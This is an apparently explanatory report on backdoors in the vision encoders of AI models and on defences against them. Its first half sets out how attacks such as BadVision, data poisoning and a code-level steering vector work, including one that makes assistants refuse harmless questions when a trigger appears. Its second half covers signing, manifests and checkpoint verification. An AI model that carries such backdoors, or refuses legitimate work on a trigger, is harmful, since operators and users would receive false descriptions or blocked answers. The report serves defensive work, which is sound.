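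Some of these figures overstate the attack's effect. In the first experiments, clean classifiers already assigned the attacker's chosen label to 38% and 46% of triggered house-number images, because the attacker had chosen the most common digit in the dataset. The effect is much clearer on traffic signs, where CLIP without a trained head assigned the attacker's label to 99.8% of triggered images, up from 2% before the attack, although it classified only 30% of ordinary images correctly.

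The trigger was also easy to see. It was a white square that covered about 10% of the picture in the first experiments and 5% in those on Google's encoder and CLIP. The researchers added it digitally, so the results are weak evidence about how well a sticker on a real road sign would work as a trigger in varying light. In every test, the operator froze the encoder and used only clean data.

In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the square with changes that people can hardly see. They first tried faint triggers that other researchers had designed for ordinary classifiers, but these worked much less well. Their explanation is that an encoder learns during pretraining to ignore small alterations, such as changes of colour, and many faint triggers resemble these.

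They also proved that, in the limiting case where an encoder gives the same embedding to every version of an image produced by its training alterations, none of those alterations can be a trigger, because the head would receive the same embedding for the triggered image and the clean one. When the triggers were unlike the training alterations, their attack succeeded on 99.09% of images on average. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which alterations the trainer used. A dishonest trainer would know this, and a republisher could often find it in the encoder's documentation.

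### False descriptions from an image assistant

An attacker needs only one wrong label to fool a classifier. An assistant such as LLaVA works from 576 patch vectors, or about 590,000 numbers, and users can ask it anything about the image. An attacker who wants its answers to support the same false account therefore has to control much more of the encoder's output.

Liu and Zhang showed that this is possible with BadVision, a 2025 attack that alters only the vision encoder. The attacker chooses a target image, for example a cat lying on a carpet, and wants the assistant to describe every triggered photograph as if it were the target. The attack has two stages. With the clean encoder fixed, the attacker looks for one faint pattern that moves the embeddings of many photographs towards the target's embedding. The pattern changes no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. The attacker then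 keeps the pattern fixed and trains the encoder to bring triggered photographs closer still, while ordinary photographs keep embeddings similar to their old ones. Because the pattern has already done part of the work, the weights need to change less. (Liu and Zhang also trained the encoder to escape detection, and the detector they tried missed the backdoor.)

They tested the attack on 10,000 images from five datasets and counted it as successful when the assistant's caption included the main content of the target. The success rate was 100% on LLaVA-1.5 and 98% to 99% on MiniGPT-4. In one example, LLaVA described a photograph of a bus as a painting of the Mona Lisa in a museum.

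The trigger also impaired question answering and object recognition. Across eight benchmarks covering these tasks and captioning, it caused an average relative error of 77.6% in LLaVA. Without the trigger, LLaVA's scores fell by only 1.4 on average. With the trigger present, LLaVA still answered nearly 35% of questions correctly on two of the question-answering benchmarks. But more than a third of those questions had two possible answers, and LLaVA's 54% accuracy on them was close to the 50% expected from guessing. On open-ended questions, it was right 14.7% of the time.

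Liu and Zhang's results also support the claim that the encoder is a shared point of failure. They put the altered encoder into the larger LLaVA-13B without further training, and the attack again succeeded every time. ImgTroj, a rival method that trains the connector and language model, needed a separate attack on each size of assistant, and succeeded on 86.3% of images with the smaller one and 65.7% with the larger. BadVision used 5,000 photographs and took eight hours, far less work than pretraining an encoder.

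The geometric argument for classifiers does not fully explain this success. On LLaVA's encoder, triggered images had an average similarity of about 0.85 to the target, which corresponds to a distance of 0.55 between vectors of length 1. At that distance, the score from the head in the earlier example could shift by as much as 2.2, more than enough to reject the image. This worst case requires the whole difference between the two embeddings to lie along the head's weights. If the difference pointed in a random direction among 1,024 dimensions, the typical shift would be about 0.07. Real differences are not random, but an attack can evidently succeed even when the embeddings are much too far apart for the argument to guarantee it.

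But an attack that works on classifiers can fail on assistants. When Liu and Zhang adapted BadEncoder to LLaVA's encoder, it succeeded on only about 2% of images and made the assistant much worse at ordinary tasks. The same method succeeded on 99% or more with MiniGPT-4's encoder. Liu and Zhang suggest that LLaVA's CLIP encoder is too small to learn the backdoor with that method while keeping its normal behaviour.

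BadVision tested two encoders, in assistants from 2023 whose developers kept the encoder frozen. Its results are good evidence about that design, which is still in use, but weaker evidence about models such as Qwen3-VL, whose developers train the encoder extensively after adopting it. The attack also requires an operator to use the attacker's altered encoder. Liu and Zhang point out that the attacker could publish a complete assistant containing it, and an operator who downloaded the assistant might never think about where the encoder came from.

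### Poisoned pretraining data

The attacks above require someone to alter the weights deliberately. An attacker can instead poison the pretraining data by planting material where the publisher collects it. The publisher can then be honest, release exactly the encoder it trained, and still distribute a compromised one.

Suppose an attacker posts pictures online that all contain the same small pattern, each with a caption about a stop sign. If the pattern is the main thing these pictures have in common, an encoder trained to match images with captions may learn to associate it with stop signs. The encoder's publisher is unlikely to notice the pattern by looking through the training data. One person checking CLIP's 400 million image-caption pairs at one per second, without stopping, would need almost 13 years.

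Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis studied such attacks in 2021 in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. Liu and Zhang later tested whether that method or a newer one, BadCLIP, could make an encoder represent triggered photographs like a chosen target image. Neither came close, raising average similarity at most from 0.232 to 0.265. Captions leave out most of an image's visual detail, so an attacker who works through captions has little control over the exact embedding. Liu and Zhang accept that poisoning can still make a classifier choose the wrong label, which requires much less control.

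Poisoning also works when an encoder learns from images alone, though less reliably. Zhang and colleagues give success rates of 61.9% and 84.6% for two methods, CTRL and BLTO, each with one way of training an encoder on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. They add that both methods depend on the operator's images resembling the pretraining data. They were presenting a rival attack and chose these figures to show the weaknesses of poisoning, so the methods may do better in other conditions. CIFAR10 has only 50,000 training images, so these results don't show how well an attacker could influence an encoder that learns from hundreds of millions.

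Poisoning gives an attacker less control than altering the weights. The attacker cannot correct the encoder's behaviour before release, and might not know which publisher will collect the images. But unlike BadEncoder, poisoning does not require the operator to take its encoder from an untrusted source. An operator who downloads the publisher's genuine file and correctly verifies it would still receive the backdoor.

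### Attacks on other parts of the model

Three papers from 2026 describe attacks that do not change the vision encoder's learned weights. One is the connector attack by Wang and colleagues, introduced earlier. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) start with a backdoor in the language model and reach it through images. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) put the backdoor in the code that runs the model.

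| Altered part | What activates the backdoor | What the operator must have done |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | An image or sound that the attacker has prepared, with a matching prompt | Taken the connector from the attacker |
| Language model | An image that the attacker has prepared | Used a language model that already has a backdoor, whose trigger the attacker knows |
| Model code | A chosen word or character in the prompt | Run altered code from the publisher or another third party |

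The connector attack depends on the operator leaving the encoder unchanged. Wang and colleagues trained a connector so that a small region of its output space made the assistant write "This is a backdoor". They then used their own copies of the public components to adjust images and sounds until the connector's output fell in that region. They did not need access to the running product because it used the same encoder.

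The team could plant the backdoor with one kind of input and activate it with another. In tests on PandaGPT, 99.5% of prepared images and 99.2% of prepared sounds activated a backdoor planted with images. When the team planted the backdoor with sounds, 74.5% of prepared images activated it. The assistant never produced the sentence on ordinary inputs.

The highest rates required fairly large changes to the images, up to 32 of 255 brightness levels. At 8 levels, the backdoor planted with images still worked 92.5% of the time, but the one planted with sounds responded to only 1.5% of images. The paper also reports high rates for text, but the researchers altered the embeddings directly, which someone using a chat window cannot do. They acknowledge that adapting the encoder or language model might weaken the attack, but argue that many operators cannot afford it.

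The attack in *Under the Skin* relies on an assistant's language model processing translated patch vectors the same way it processes word embeddings. If a particular trigger word makes the model misbehave, a patch vector close to that word's embedding may do the same. The attacker therefore looks for a small change δ to an image x that makes the encoder and connector map some patch of x + δ close to the trigger word's embedding. The attack doesn't require altering the encoder, and the user's question can be innocent.

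The search often fails, however. In a test on eight assistants, with 100 photographs each and up to 500 steps per photograph, it found working images for five of them. It succeeded on all 100 photographs for LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B, but on only 4 for two of the other successful cases. The attacker also needs the model's weights and the original trigger word, so the attack is available mainly to someone who planted the first backdoor or has learned its details.

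Liu and Zhang's measurements only partly support the paper's argument that attackers have good reason to start with the language side because the vision encoder is large and developers usually freeze it. BadVision took eight hours, compared with one and a half for ImgTroj, but it needed less graphics memory (27 GB compared with 38 GB), and one altered encoder worked in assistants of both sizes. Freezing the encoder also doesn't stop an attacker from changing the file beforehand.

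Briglia and colleagues avoid training altogether. They add a step to the model's code that computes

φ′ = φ + T·v,

where φ is an internal vector partway through the model and v is a fixed vector. T is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, so the model normally runs as if the step were not there. To find v, they take the average internal vector for prompts that produce the behaviour they want and subtract the average for prompts that do not. For example, the difference between requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers gives a vector that makes it refuse harmless questions. With the trigger present, Qwen3-VL-8B refused every question in two datasets, and LLaVA-1.5 refused 98.7% in one and 99.8% in the other. Accuracy without the trigger did not change.

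The researchers applied the same method to text encoders, which image generators use to interpret prompts. Developers reuse these encoders across generators much as they reuse CLIP across assistants. When harmless prompts contained the trigger, the share of images that a checking model classed as violent rose from almost none to 27% with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 91% with the newer FLUX-1. An attack on image search had much worse side effects. At the setting the team judged best, the share of top results showing a woman rose from 15% to 65% under the trigger, but the share of searches that returned the correct image first fell from 35% to 12%, a decline users might well notice.

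Reading the code is a poor safeguard. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and altered files for two models. None raised a security concern at first, and only one found a backdoor after being warned there might be one. The group was small, but its task was easier than a real audit because the reviewers had only the relevant files to read. An operator can avoid this particular attack by loading the weights with an official copy of the software, if that software supports the model. Refusing to run any custom code would also rule out many legitimate models.

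### Misleading images that need no tampering

An attacker can also exploit a public encoder that nobody has tampered with. If an operator uses CLIP unchanged, anyone can download the same weights, compute the same embeddings and adjust an image until its embedding resembles the embedding of something else. The attacker can do this in advance on a private computer, without querying the operator's system.

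The geometric argument applies here too, because it depends only on the distance between two embeddings, however the attacker achieved it. If a prepared image has a similarity of 0.98 to a stop sign that the head recognises, the same limit on the score applies. Wang and colleagues' connector study describes an earlier paper, *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2024), in which attackers altered one kind of input, such as an image, so that its embedding resembled that of another kind, such as a piece of text. The altered inputs caused errors in several tasks that relied on the same encoder.

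Such images are less convenient for an attacker than a backdoor, because finding one pattern that works on every photograph is hard. Liu and Zhang tried a single faint pattern on unaltered encoders as a baseline for BadVision. On LLaVA it raised the average similarity to the target from 0.29 to 0.56, and the assistant described the target in 10% to 53% of cases, depending on the dataset. On MiniGPT-4 the rate was never above 3%. Liu and Zhang regard the method as ineffective, and LLaVA's benchmark scores stayed about the same. But the 53% rate came from VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people, who would find it particularly hard to notice a false description.

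Adjusting each image separately works better than applying a single pattern to all of them. When Wang and colleagues tested both on PandaGPT with a clean connector, separate adjustments made the assistant produce the chosen sentence for 81.5% of the images, while the single pattern never did. They assumed the attacker had detailed feedback from the whole assistant, so their comparison overstates what an attacker could achieve with the encoder alone. Still, an attacker who uploads documents or product photographs to an online service has time to prepare each one, but one who wants to mislead a moving vehicle's camera does not control the rest of the picture and would gain much more from a backdoor with one reusable trigger.

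An operator cannot prevent these attacks by checking the encoder's origin or looking for a backdoor, since the file is genuine and clean. Fine-tuning would make the product's encoder differ more from the attacker's public copy, but none of these experiments measured how much fine-tuning would make prepared images fail.

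## Verifying who published a checkpoint

Jia and colleagues describe an attacker who alters a clean encoder and uploads it again. An operator can defeat this attack by checking that the downloaded files are the ones the trainer released, and many security engineers think this check should come before any other. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that includes Google, NVIDIA and IBM, notes in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that operators can seldom inspect how a model was made. It recommends that publishers sign specific claims about their models and that each operator decide whose claims to accept. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* applies the same reasoning to the company's model catalogue, NGC. RAND's *Model Manipulation* rates tampering with a pretrained model as moderately difficult and cites weak control over provenance as one reason it has become easier.

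Government agencies give similar advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) revised its guidance on AI supply chains in March with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, tells organisations to use models from reputable providers, check them when retrieving them and keep a list of each system's components. It also matches many of the risks it covers to an attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute.

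The UK government's code, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, asks developers to release hashes of model components, according to *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The government submitted the code to the standards body ETSI as the basis for a standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard. AI News describes the same hash requirement in the ETSI standard. Hashes provide weaker verification than the signatures the industry groups recommend.

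### From a repository name to a signed training record

A repository name is the weakest evidence of origin, though many engineers rely on it. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people who build on models from Hugging Face and found that they commonly chose models from leading companies such as Google and Meta. That is sensible if the account belongs to the company, but only 3.19% of organisations on the site had been verified. Anyone with write access to an organisation's account could also change every model it owned. Names are also easy to misread, as with TitanML's copy of LLaVA.

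The next check is to pin a revision. Hugging Face keeps each model in a git repository, which stores earlier versions and gives each one an identifier derived from its files and history. An operator can set the loading software to use that identifier and request the same version every time, even after someone uploads a new one. Pinning protects against later changes, but an operator who pins an altered version will keep getting it.

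A published hash is stronger evidence, but if it appears on the same page as the download, anyone who controls the page can replace both. NVIDIA's software for running models automatically compares downloaded files with expected checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes signature checking as a separate step.

A signed manifest lists every file in the model with its hash, and the publisher signs the list. The signature ties the hashes to an identity, so it no longer matters where the operator got them.

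A signed training record is the most complete check because it covers how the publisher made the model as well as which files it released. In the Coalition for Secure AI's format, the signer attests that a model came from a particular process and set of inputs. To produce such records, Google (2023) proposed adapting Sigstore, a signing service, and SLSA, a set of rules for building software securely and recording how it was built. Operators still have to trust the signer to record the training truthfully. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system called Atlas that reduces the need for this trust by running the recording software in a protected part of the processor, where it is harder to tamper with.

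Signed records of how a model was trained were still mostly a plan in 2025. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced the first full release of its model-signing tool, calls trusted provenance for training a future step. Operators can expect a signed manifest from some publishers today, but not a signed account of the training.

### Signing a model, step by step

The model-signing project is a joint effort by Sigstore, Google, NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The project released version 1.0 of its tool in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out a standard signature format that other tools could use.

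The publisher first hashes each file Fᵢ with a hash function H to get hᵢ = H(Fᵢ), which is 32 bytes long with the common SHA-256 algorithm. It then lists the file names and hashes in a manifest M, using a fixed order and format so that the same model always produces the same manifest. Finally, it signs the manifest with a private key k to get the signature σ = Sign(k, M). The signature covers only the short manifest, but it protects every byte of a 14 GB model because the manifest contains the hash of every file.

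Signing each file separately would be weaker than signing a single manifest that lists which files belong together. Someone could combine genuine weights from one release with a genuine tokenizer from another, and every file's signature would still be valid. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends hashing very large files in portions so that software can process several portions at once.

The publisher has a choice of keys:

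- It can create a key pair, keep the private key and give operators the public key. This is simple, but operators need a trustworthy way to get the public key, and anyone who steals the private key can sign in the publisher's name.
- It can use a certificate, in which an authority that operators already trust vouches that a public key belongs to the publisher. Companies often run such an authority themselves. A stolen private key is still dangerous.
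- It can sign with a short-lived identity through Sigstore. The person or automated training job logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate for that identity which lasts just long enough to sign one model. There is no long-term key to steal, but whoever controls the login can sign.

With the third method, Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record that can only be added to. The publisher distributes proof of the log entry with the model, so operators can verify the signature years after the certificate expires. The publisher can also check the log for signatures in its name that it did not make. Sigstore is meant to address the threat of a rogue employee who releases a model as if the company had approved it. The log cannot prevent that release, and it does not help a publisher who never reads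 it.

To verify a model, the operator needs the files, the signature and the expected identity or public key. The software checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and was made by that identity or key, then recomputes the hash of every file on disk and compares it with the manifest. If any hash differs, verification fails. The operator should also reject files that the manifest does not list, because an attacker could add loading code alongside genuine weights, and Briglia and colleagues' attack used only altered code.

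The Coalition for Secure AI advises publishers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before release. NVIDIA signs just before it publishes to NGC, so its signature protects the model on its way to the operator but does not cover anything that happened earlier inside NVIDIA. NVIDIA illustrates its "signed" badge with Meta's Llama 3.1, where the signature proves that NVIDIA released that copy. An operator who wanted to confirm that Meta had trained those weights would need Meta's signature or would have to trust that NVIDIA had checked.

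The verification tool is also a download. NVIDIA recommends comparing its hash with a known value before installing it, since a counterfeit tool could approve any checkpoint.

### An altered weight, an altered tokenizer and a stolen account

Suppose an operator wants to classify photographs with an encoder like CLIP, which can compare them with phrases such as "a photo of a stop sign". The laboratory that trained the encoder released it with a signed manifest and a signed training record, and posted the weight file's hash on its website. The operator downloads the encoder from a republisher, who claims to have copied everything unchanged, including the signatures. Using a republisher is fine because the signature is a separate file that remains valid wherever the model is hosted.

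The table shows the result each check would give in three cases. In the first, the republisher altered one weight. In the second, the republisher altered only the tokenizer. In the third, a thief took over the laboratory's account on the hosting site and uploaded altered weights, which an honest republisher then copied. The thief cannot sign as the laboratory or edit its website.

| Check | Altered weight | Altered tokenizer | Stolen account |
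|---|---|---|---|
| Repository name | No warning | No warning | No warning |
| Pinned revision | No warning if the operator pinned after the change | The same | The same |
| Hash of the weight file | Mismatch | Match, because the weights are genuine | Mismatch |
| Signed manifest | Fails on the weight file | Fails on the tokenizer file | Fails, or there is no signature from the laboratory |
| Signed training record | Mismatch with the recorded model | Mismatch only if the record covers the tokenizer | Mismatch with the recorded model |

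An operator can tell from a mismatch that the file is different, but not whether one weight changed or all of them, or whether the republisher only quantized it.

In the second case, a matching hash for the weight file would falsely reassure the operator. An altered tokenizer could convert "a photo of a stop sign" into the numbers for some other phrase, and the operator would then compare photographs with the wrong text embedding even though every weight was genuine. The Coalition for Secure AI lets operators verify only the files they use, which is reasonable when a repository holds the same weights in several formats, but operators who do this still need to verify the small files they use, such as the tokenizer.

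The signed manifest catches all three changes only if the operator checks that the laboratory signed it. A dishonest republisher could make a new manifest for the altered files and sign it in its own name, and a tool that accepted any valid signature would approve it. The operator therefore has to give Sigstore's command the expected identity and the service that issued it, and must get both from a reliable source, such as the laboratory's website or an earlier release. The operator must also treat a missing signature as a failure, because an attacker's simplest option is to delete the signature.

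The third case is worse if the laboratory signs through Sigstore using the same login that the thief stole. The thief can then obtain a certificate in the laboratory's name, and the altered encoder will pass verification. The attack would still be detectable, because the encoder would not match the hash on the laboratory's website and the log would contain a signature the laboratory never made. A laboratory can reduce this risk by signing from an automated job that has its own identity, instead of from an employee's account, so that the thief would have to break into two systems.

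### Bills of materials and model cards

A bill of materials is a structured list of the components in a product. For an assistant like LLaVA, it might list the CLIP encoder, the language model and the connector, with the version and supplier of each. NCSC-NZ tells organisations to require and maintain such a list for their AI systems. Two common formats are CycloneDX's Machine Learning Bill of Materials (ML-BOM) and SPDX, an international standard that many software companies already use. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the joint guidance refers readers to CycloneDX.

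Listing a component does not prove that the product contains it. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, notes that CycloneDX and SPDX record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic verification. The operator therefore has to trust whoever wrote the list, usually the supplier. If the list includes a hash of the encoder file, the operator can at least confirm that it describes the file on disk, but a name alone is no better evidence than the OpenAI address in LLaVA's configuration file.

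Publishers can sign a bill of materials. The signature ties the list to a person or organisation that can then be held accountable for its contents, but the list can still be wrong.

A model card is a page the publisher writes to describe a model to potential users, usually covering its training data, intended uses and test results. Gan and Ghodsi note that there is no certain way to verify a card's claims. Jiang and colleagues found documentation missing or inadequate for 80% of the models they examined. SpanBERT, the ninth most downloaded model on Hugging Face at the time, with 6.9 million downloads a month, had no card.

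The Coalition for Secure AI suggests turning the important statements in a model card into signed claims, for example that model X scored above a given threshold on a named test. Third parties can sign such claims too. A hospital group could test a pathology encoder on its own slides and sign the result with the encoder's hash, so another hospital could rely on a tester it knows. A third party's signature seems more useful than the publisher's signature on its own card, because the publisher has an interest in a good result.

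### Checking the weights as they load

Verifying a model once, just after download, does not protect it from someone who later gains access to the operator's storage. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a second check immediately before loading. This check takes time, especially for a service that loads large models often. On Gan and Ghodsi's test machine, GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, depending on the algorithm.

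The Sentry system moves the check to the graphics processor (GPU), where the model will run. It hashes the weights after loading them into GPU memory, so nobody can alter the files between the check and the loading. Some fast servers copy models from storage straight to the GPU, and a check on the main processor would force them to copy the models by a slower route.

Ordinary hashing is poorly suited to a GPU because each step depends on the one before. Sentry instead divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes the blocks in parallel. It then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. In this structure, called a Merkle tree, changing any weight changes the final hash.

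The fastest version of Sentry hashed models between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU. The largest gain was with the SHA3 algorithm. With the more common SHA-256, the speed-up was at most about 30 times on the same GPU, because CPUs have special instructions for it. The comparison somewhat overstates Sentry's advantage, since the CPU baseline hashed each model sequentially. Hashing files or portions in parallel on the CPU, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends, would narrow the gap.

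The other overheads were small. The fastest version needed 54 MB of extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL, which took up 8.6 GB. A simpler version that first copied all the weights into one place needed another 8.6 GB. Signing took about 9 milliseconds.

Operators who use a small frozen encoder hardly need this speed. At the slowest rate Gan and Ghodsi measured, an ordinary processor would hash the 0.6 GB CLIP encoder in about two seconds. That is fast enough to hash the encoder every time the service starts, without special software.

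Sentry's option of a separate hash for each layer may be more valuable to downstream operators. When an operator fine-tunes an assistant and saves it, the frozen encoder often ends up in the same file as the altered language model. The hash of the whole file no longer matches anything the publisher signed, but the hashes of the encoder's layers should still match if the software has kept their names and numbers unchanged. Gan and Ghodsi mention that an auditor could use layer hashes to confirm that fine-tuning changed only the intended layers. Even for ResNet152, an image network with 932 separately stored layers, the extra hashes took up only 295 kB, or 0.11% of the model. However, this check requires the publisher to have signed the layer hashes.

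Sentry also checks training data. It hashes each image and adds the hashes together, discarding overflow, to get a hash for the whole dataset. The sum stays the same when training software shuffles the images. In a test on small photographs, checking took 13% of data preparation time, compared with 41% on the main processor. A publisher could use this check to support a signed training record. It would show that the images were the ones the data supplier had signed, but not that they were free of poison.

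Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine running Sentry is secure, so an attacker who controls it is outside their threat model. Sentry runs only on NVIDIA's GPUs, and the largest model they tested is small by current standards.

### How many publishers sign

Jiang and colleagues copied 63,182 model repositories from Hugging Face in August 2022 and found signed commits in only 132 of them (0.21%). Only two verified organisations had any repository with a signed commit.

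These figures measure commit signing, which is different from model signing. A commit is one recorded change to a repository. Its signature shows who made that change, and an operator can check it only with the repository's history. A model signature covers a complete set of files, and anyone who has the files can check it, even if they came from a republisher or a USB stick. A repository can have either kind of signature without the other. The model-signing tool also came out more than two and a half years after the count, so the 0.21% figure is not an estimate of how many publishers use it now.

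NVIDIA is the clearest example of adoption. It announced that it had signed all NVIDIA-published models in NGC since March 2025, and described itself as the first major model hub to do so. In its secure development documentation, NVIDIA writes more cautiously that it has started signing models in the catalogue and aims eventually to sign them all. The two statements may refer to different sets of models, since NGC also holds other companies' work. Operators can check whether a particular model is signed by looking for a badge on its page.

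Sigstore designed its tool so that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle could verify models on upload and display the result. Operators could then trust the site's check or repeat it themselves. Trusting the site's check is easier, but it brings back the dependence on the site that signatures were meant to remove.

An operator must reject every model without the right signature for signing to completely eliminate the risk of a distributor altering a model, as the Coalition for Secure AI says it does. Adoption is patchy, so a company with that rule would currently have to give up many useful encoders. LLaVA's developers could not have required a signature for CLIP in 2023, before the signing tool existed. As a compromise, a company can require signatures where publishers offer them and record its own hash of every other model on first use, which at least exposes later changes.

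### What a valid signature proves

The main objection to signing is that a signature establishes who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model behaves well. A dishonest trainer can sign a compromised encoder, and so can an honest one who does not know the data was poisoned. Liu and Tsai (2026) raise a similar problem with converted models in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. A signature on a converted copy proves who made the copy but not that it is faithful to the original.

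Supporters of signing largely acknowledge its limits. The Coalition for Secure AI states that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and tells publishers to test their models as well. NCSC-NZ likewise warns that verifying a signed dataset does not cover anything that happened before publication.

Supporters of signing argue that knowing the publisher is very useful even when an encoder is compromised. If the encoder's signature is valid, investigators can rule out the republisher, the hosting site and anyone who had access to the file in transit. That leaves the publisher, its staff, its data suppliers and whoever might have stolen its signing identity. The publisher cannot plausibly deny having released the file, and the signing log may show when the publisher signed it. Operators can then stop accepting models from that identity, which gives publishers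 a reason to be careful.

Revoking a bad release leaves its signature mathematically valid, and the log preserves the proof of it. To stop the release, operators have to hear about the problem, add the file's hash to a list of models they refuse, and find every product that already contains the file. With a good bill of materials, a company could search for the hash and find all five classifiers that share the encoder, rather than having to ask each team what it had installed.

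The threat of losing trust works best on publishers with a reputation to protect. Releasing an encoder with a deliberate backdoor would hurt Google or NVIDIA for years, whereas someone with an anonymous account can sign a model just as validly and open another account the next day. Signatures are therefore most useful when operators accept only a short list of established publishers. The engineers Jiang and colleagues interviewed were already doing roughly this, choosing models by publisher name.

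A signature also helps identify who published a backdoored checkpoint only after someone has discovered the backdoor. Ordinary quality tests seldom reveal backdoors, so nobody has a reason to look at the signature again until a trigger appears in use or a test of the weights finds something.

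## Tracing checkpoints that have been converted or fine-tuned

A signature covers one exact set of files, and operators often run a different set. Someone may have converted the model to another format, stored its weights at lower precision, merged it with a second model or trained it further. After any of these changes, the publisher's signature no longer matches, and a new signature from whoever made the change cannot show that the copy is faithful. To connect the new file to the signed original, someone must repeat the change exactly or measure how much of the original remains.

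How hard it is to trace a checkpoint depends on what was done to its weights. Converting the file format can leave the weights unchanged. Quantization replaces each weight with a less precise value, using rules that someone else could in principle follow. Merging usually averages the weights of several models, and anyone who has those models and their proportions can repeat the calculation. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat because it requires the same training data in the same order and often the same hardware.

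### Comparing a frozen encoder with its reference copy

The easiest case is an encoder that stayed frozen while its developers trained everything around it. Its weights should be identical to the published ones. As with Sentry's layer hashes, an operator can compare them piece by piece, but a reference copy takes the place of hashes signed by the publisher. For the CLIP encoder in the converted copy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the check would go as follows:

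1. Get a reference copy of CLIP from a trusted source and verify its signature or hash, if it has one.
2. List the encoder's tensors (named arrays of weights) in both models. CLIP's image encoder has 24 layers with 16 tensors each and seven tensors outside the layers, which makes 391.
3. Match the names. Inside an assistant, each name usually has an extra prefix, such as "vision_tower". CLIP's text encoder has no counterpart in LLaVA, so the operator can ignore it.
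4. Cast the reference copy to the precision of the assistant's weights, for example from 32 bits per number to 16.
5. Hash each pair of tensors, along with their shapes, and compare.

If LLaVA's developers did keep the encoder frozen, all 391 pairs should match. If they do, the signature or hash that verified the reference copy also verifies the encoder inside the assistant, no matter who converted or republished the larger file. If a republisher had planted a backdoor with BadEncoder or BadVision, the encoder would fail the check, because both attacks change its weights.

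Step 4 needs care because there are two common 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16, and rounding twice can give a different result from rounding once. For example, the weight 1.00415 becomes 1.0078125 when rounded directly to bfloat16. If someone first saved it as float16, it became 1.00390625, exactly halfway between two bfloat16 values, and the usual rule for ties then rounds it down to 1. An operator who gets scattered mismatches of this size should try the other conversion route before suspecting tampering.

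The check follows from what "frozen" means, but Liu and Tsai provide some evidence that it would work. In their study of quantized language models, they also compared files by hashing one tensor at a time. When they converted the developer's original checkpoint of one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the software the republisher had used, they reproduced the republisher's 16-bit file bit for bit. A newer version of the software produced the same tensors with different metadata.

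Several ordinary changes can break the comparison:

- **Rearranged tensors.** Some software stores three attention matrices as one, so the operator has to split them first.
- **Removed layers.** Assistants like LLaVA often read CLIP's second-to-last layer, so a developer can delete the last one to save memory. The remaining tensors should still match.
- **A new image size.** Developers may stretch the tensor that encodes each patch's position in the image. That tensor will differ while the others match.
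- **Quantization.** Every quantized tensor will differ, and the operator has to quantize the reference copy in the same way before comparing.
- **An encoder that somebody trained after all.** Most or all of the tensors will differ, and the hashes cannot distinguish harmless training from a planted backdoor. Small differences are not reassuring either, since BadVision's first stage reduces how much the weights have to change.

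An operator could also skip the comparison and load the reference encoder in place of the downloaded one. If the encoder was frozen during training, the assistant should behave exactly as before. If its answers get worse, somebody probably trained the encoder, and the connector now depends on the trained version.

Neither approach covers the connector, the language model, the model code or the preprocessing settings, though the settings file is small enough to compare by eye.

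### Rebuilding a quantized model

Liu and Tsai studied models in GGUF, a common format for running language models on personal computers. llama.cpp, the usual software for making these files, divides the weights into small blocks. In a 4-bit file, it stores one scale for each block and one of 16 codes for each weight, and the weight is roughly its code times the scale. The software searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. It can also use an importance matrix, a file of statistics about which weights matter most, made by running the model on sample text.

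Liu and Tsai define the Independent Verifiability Rate as the share of published files that an outsider can rebuild bit for bit:

IVR = files an outsider can rebuild exactly / files evaluated.

Their main count includes a repository only if its publisher disclosed everything an outsider needs: the original weights, the software version, the importance matrix if there was one, and the build environment, including the compiler and its settings. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and dropped two that contained no weights. None of the remaining 198 qualified.

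The zero overstates the problem, because GGUF has no field for the build environment. No file could have passed on its metadata alone, and none of the model cards recorded the build environment either. The original weights and any importance matrix were available for 148 of the 198, or 75%. That figure is generous because it accepts the full-precision weights of whatever base model the repository names, which for a fine-tuned model may be the parent's weights. If the repository itself must contain a full-precision file, the count is 111.

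Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, all by one publisher who discloses more than most. Using only the model cards and the files those cards point to, they rebuilt one. After adding just two settings that the cards omit, they rebuilt seven of the eight on an ordinary x86 processor and five on an ARM one.

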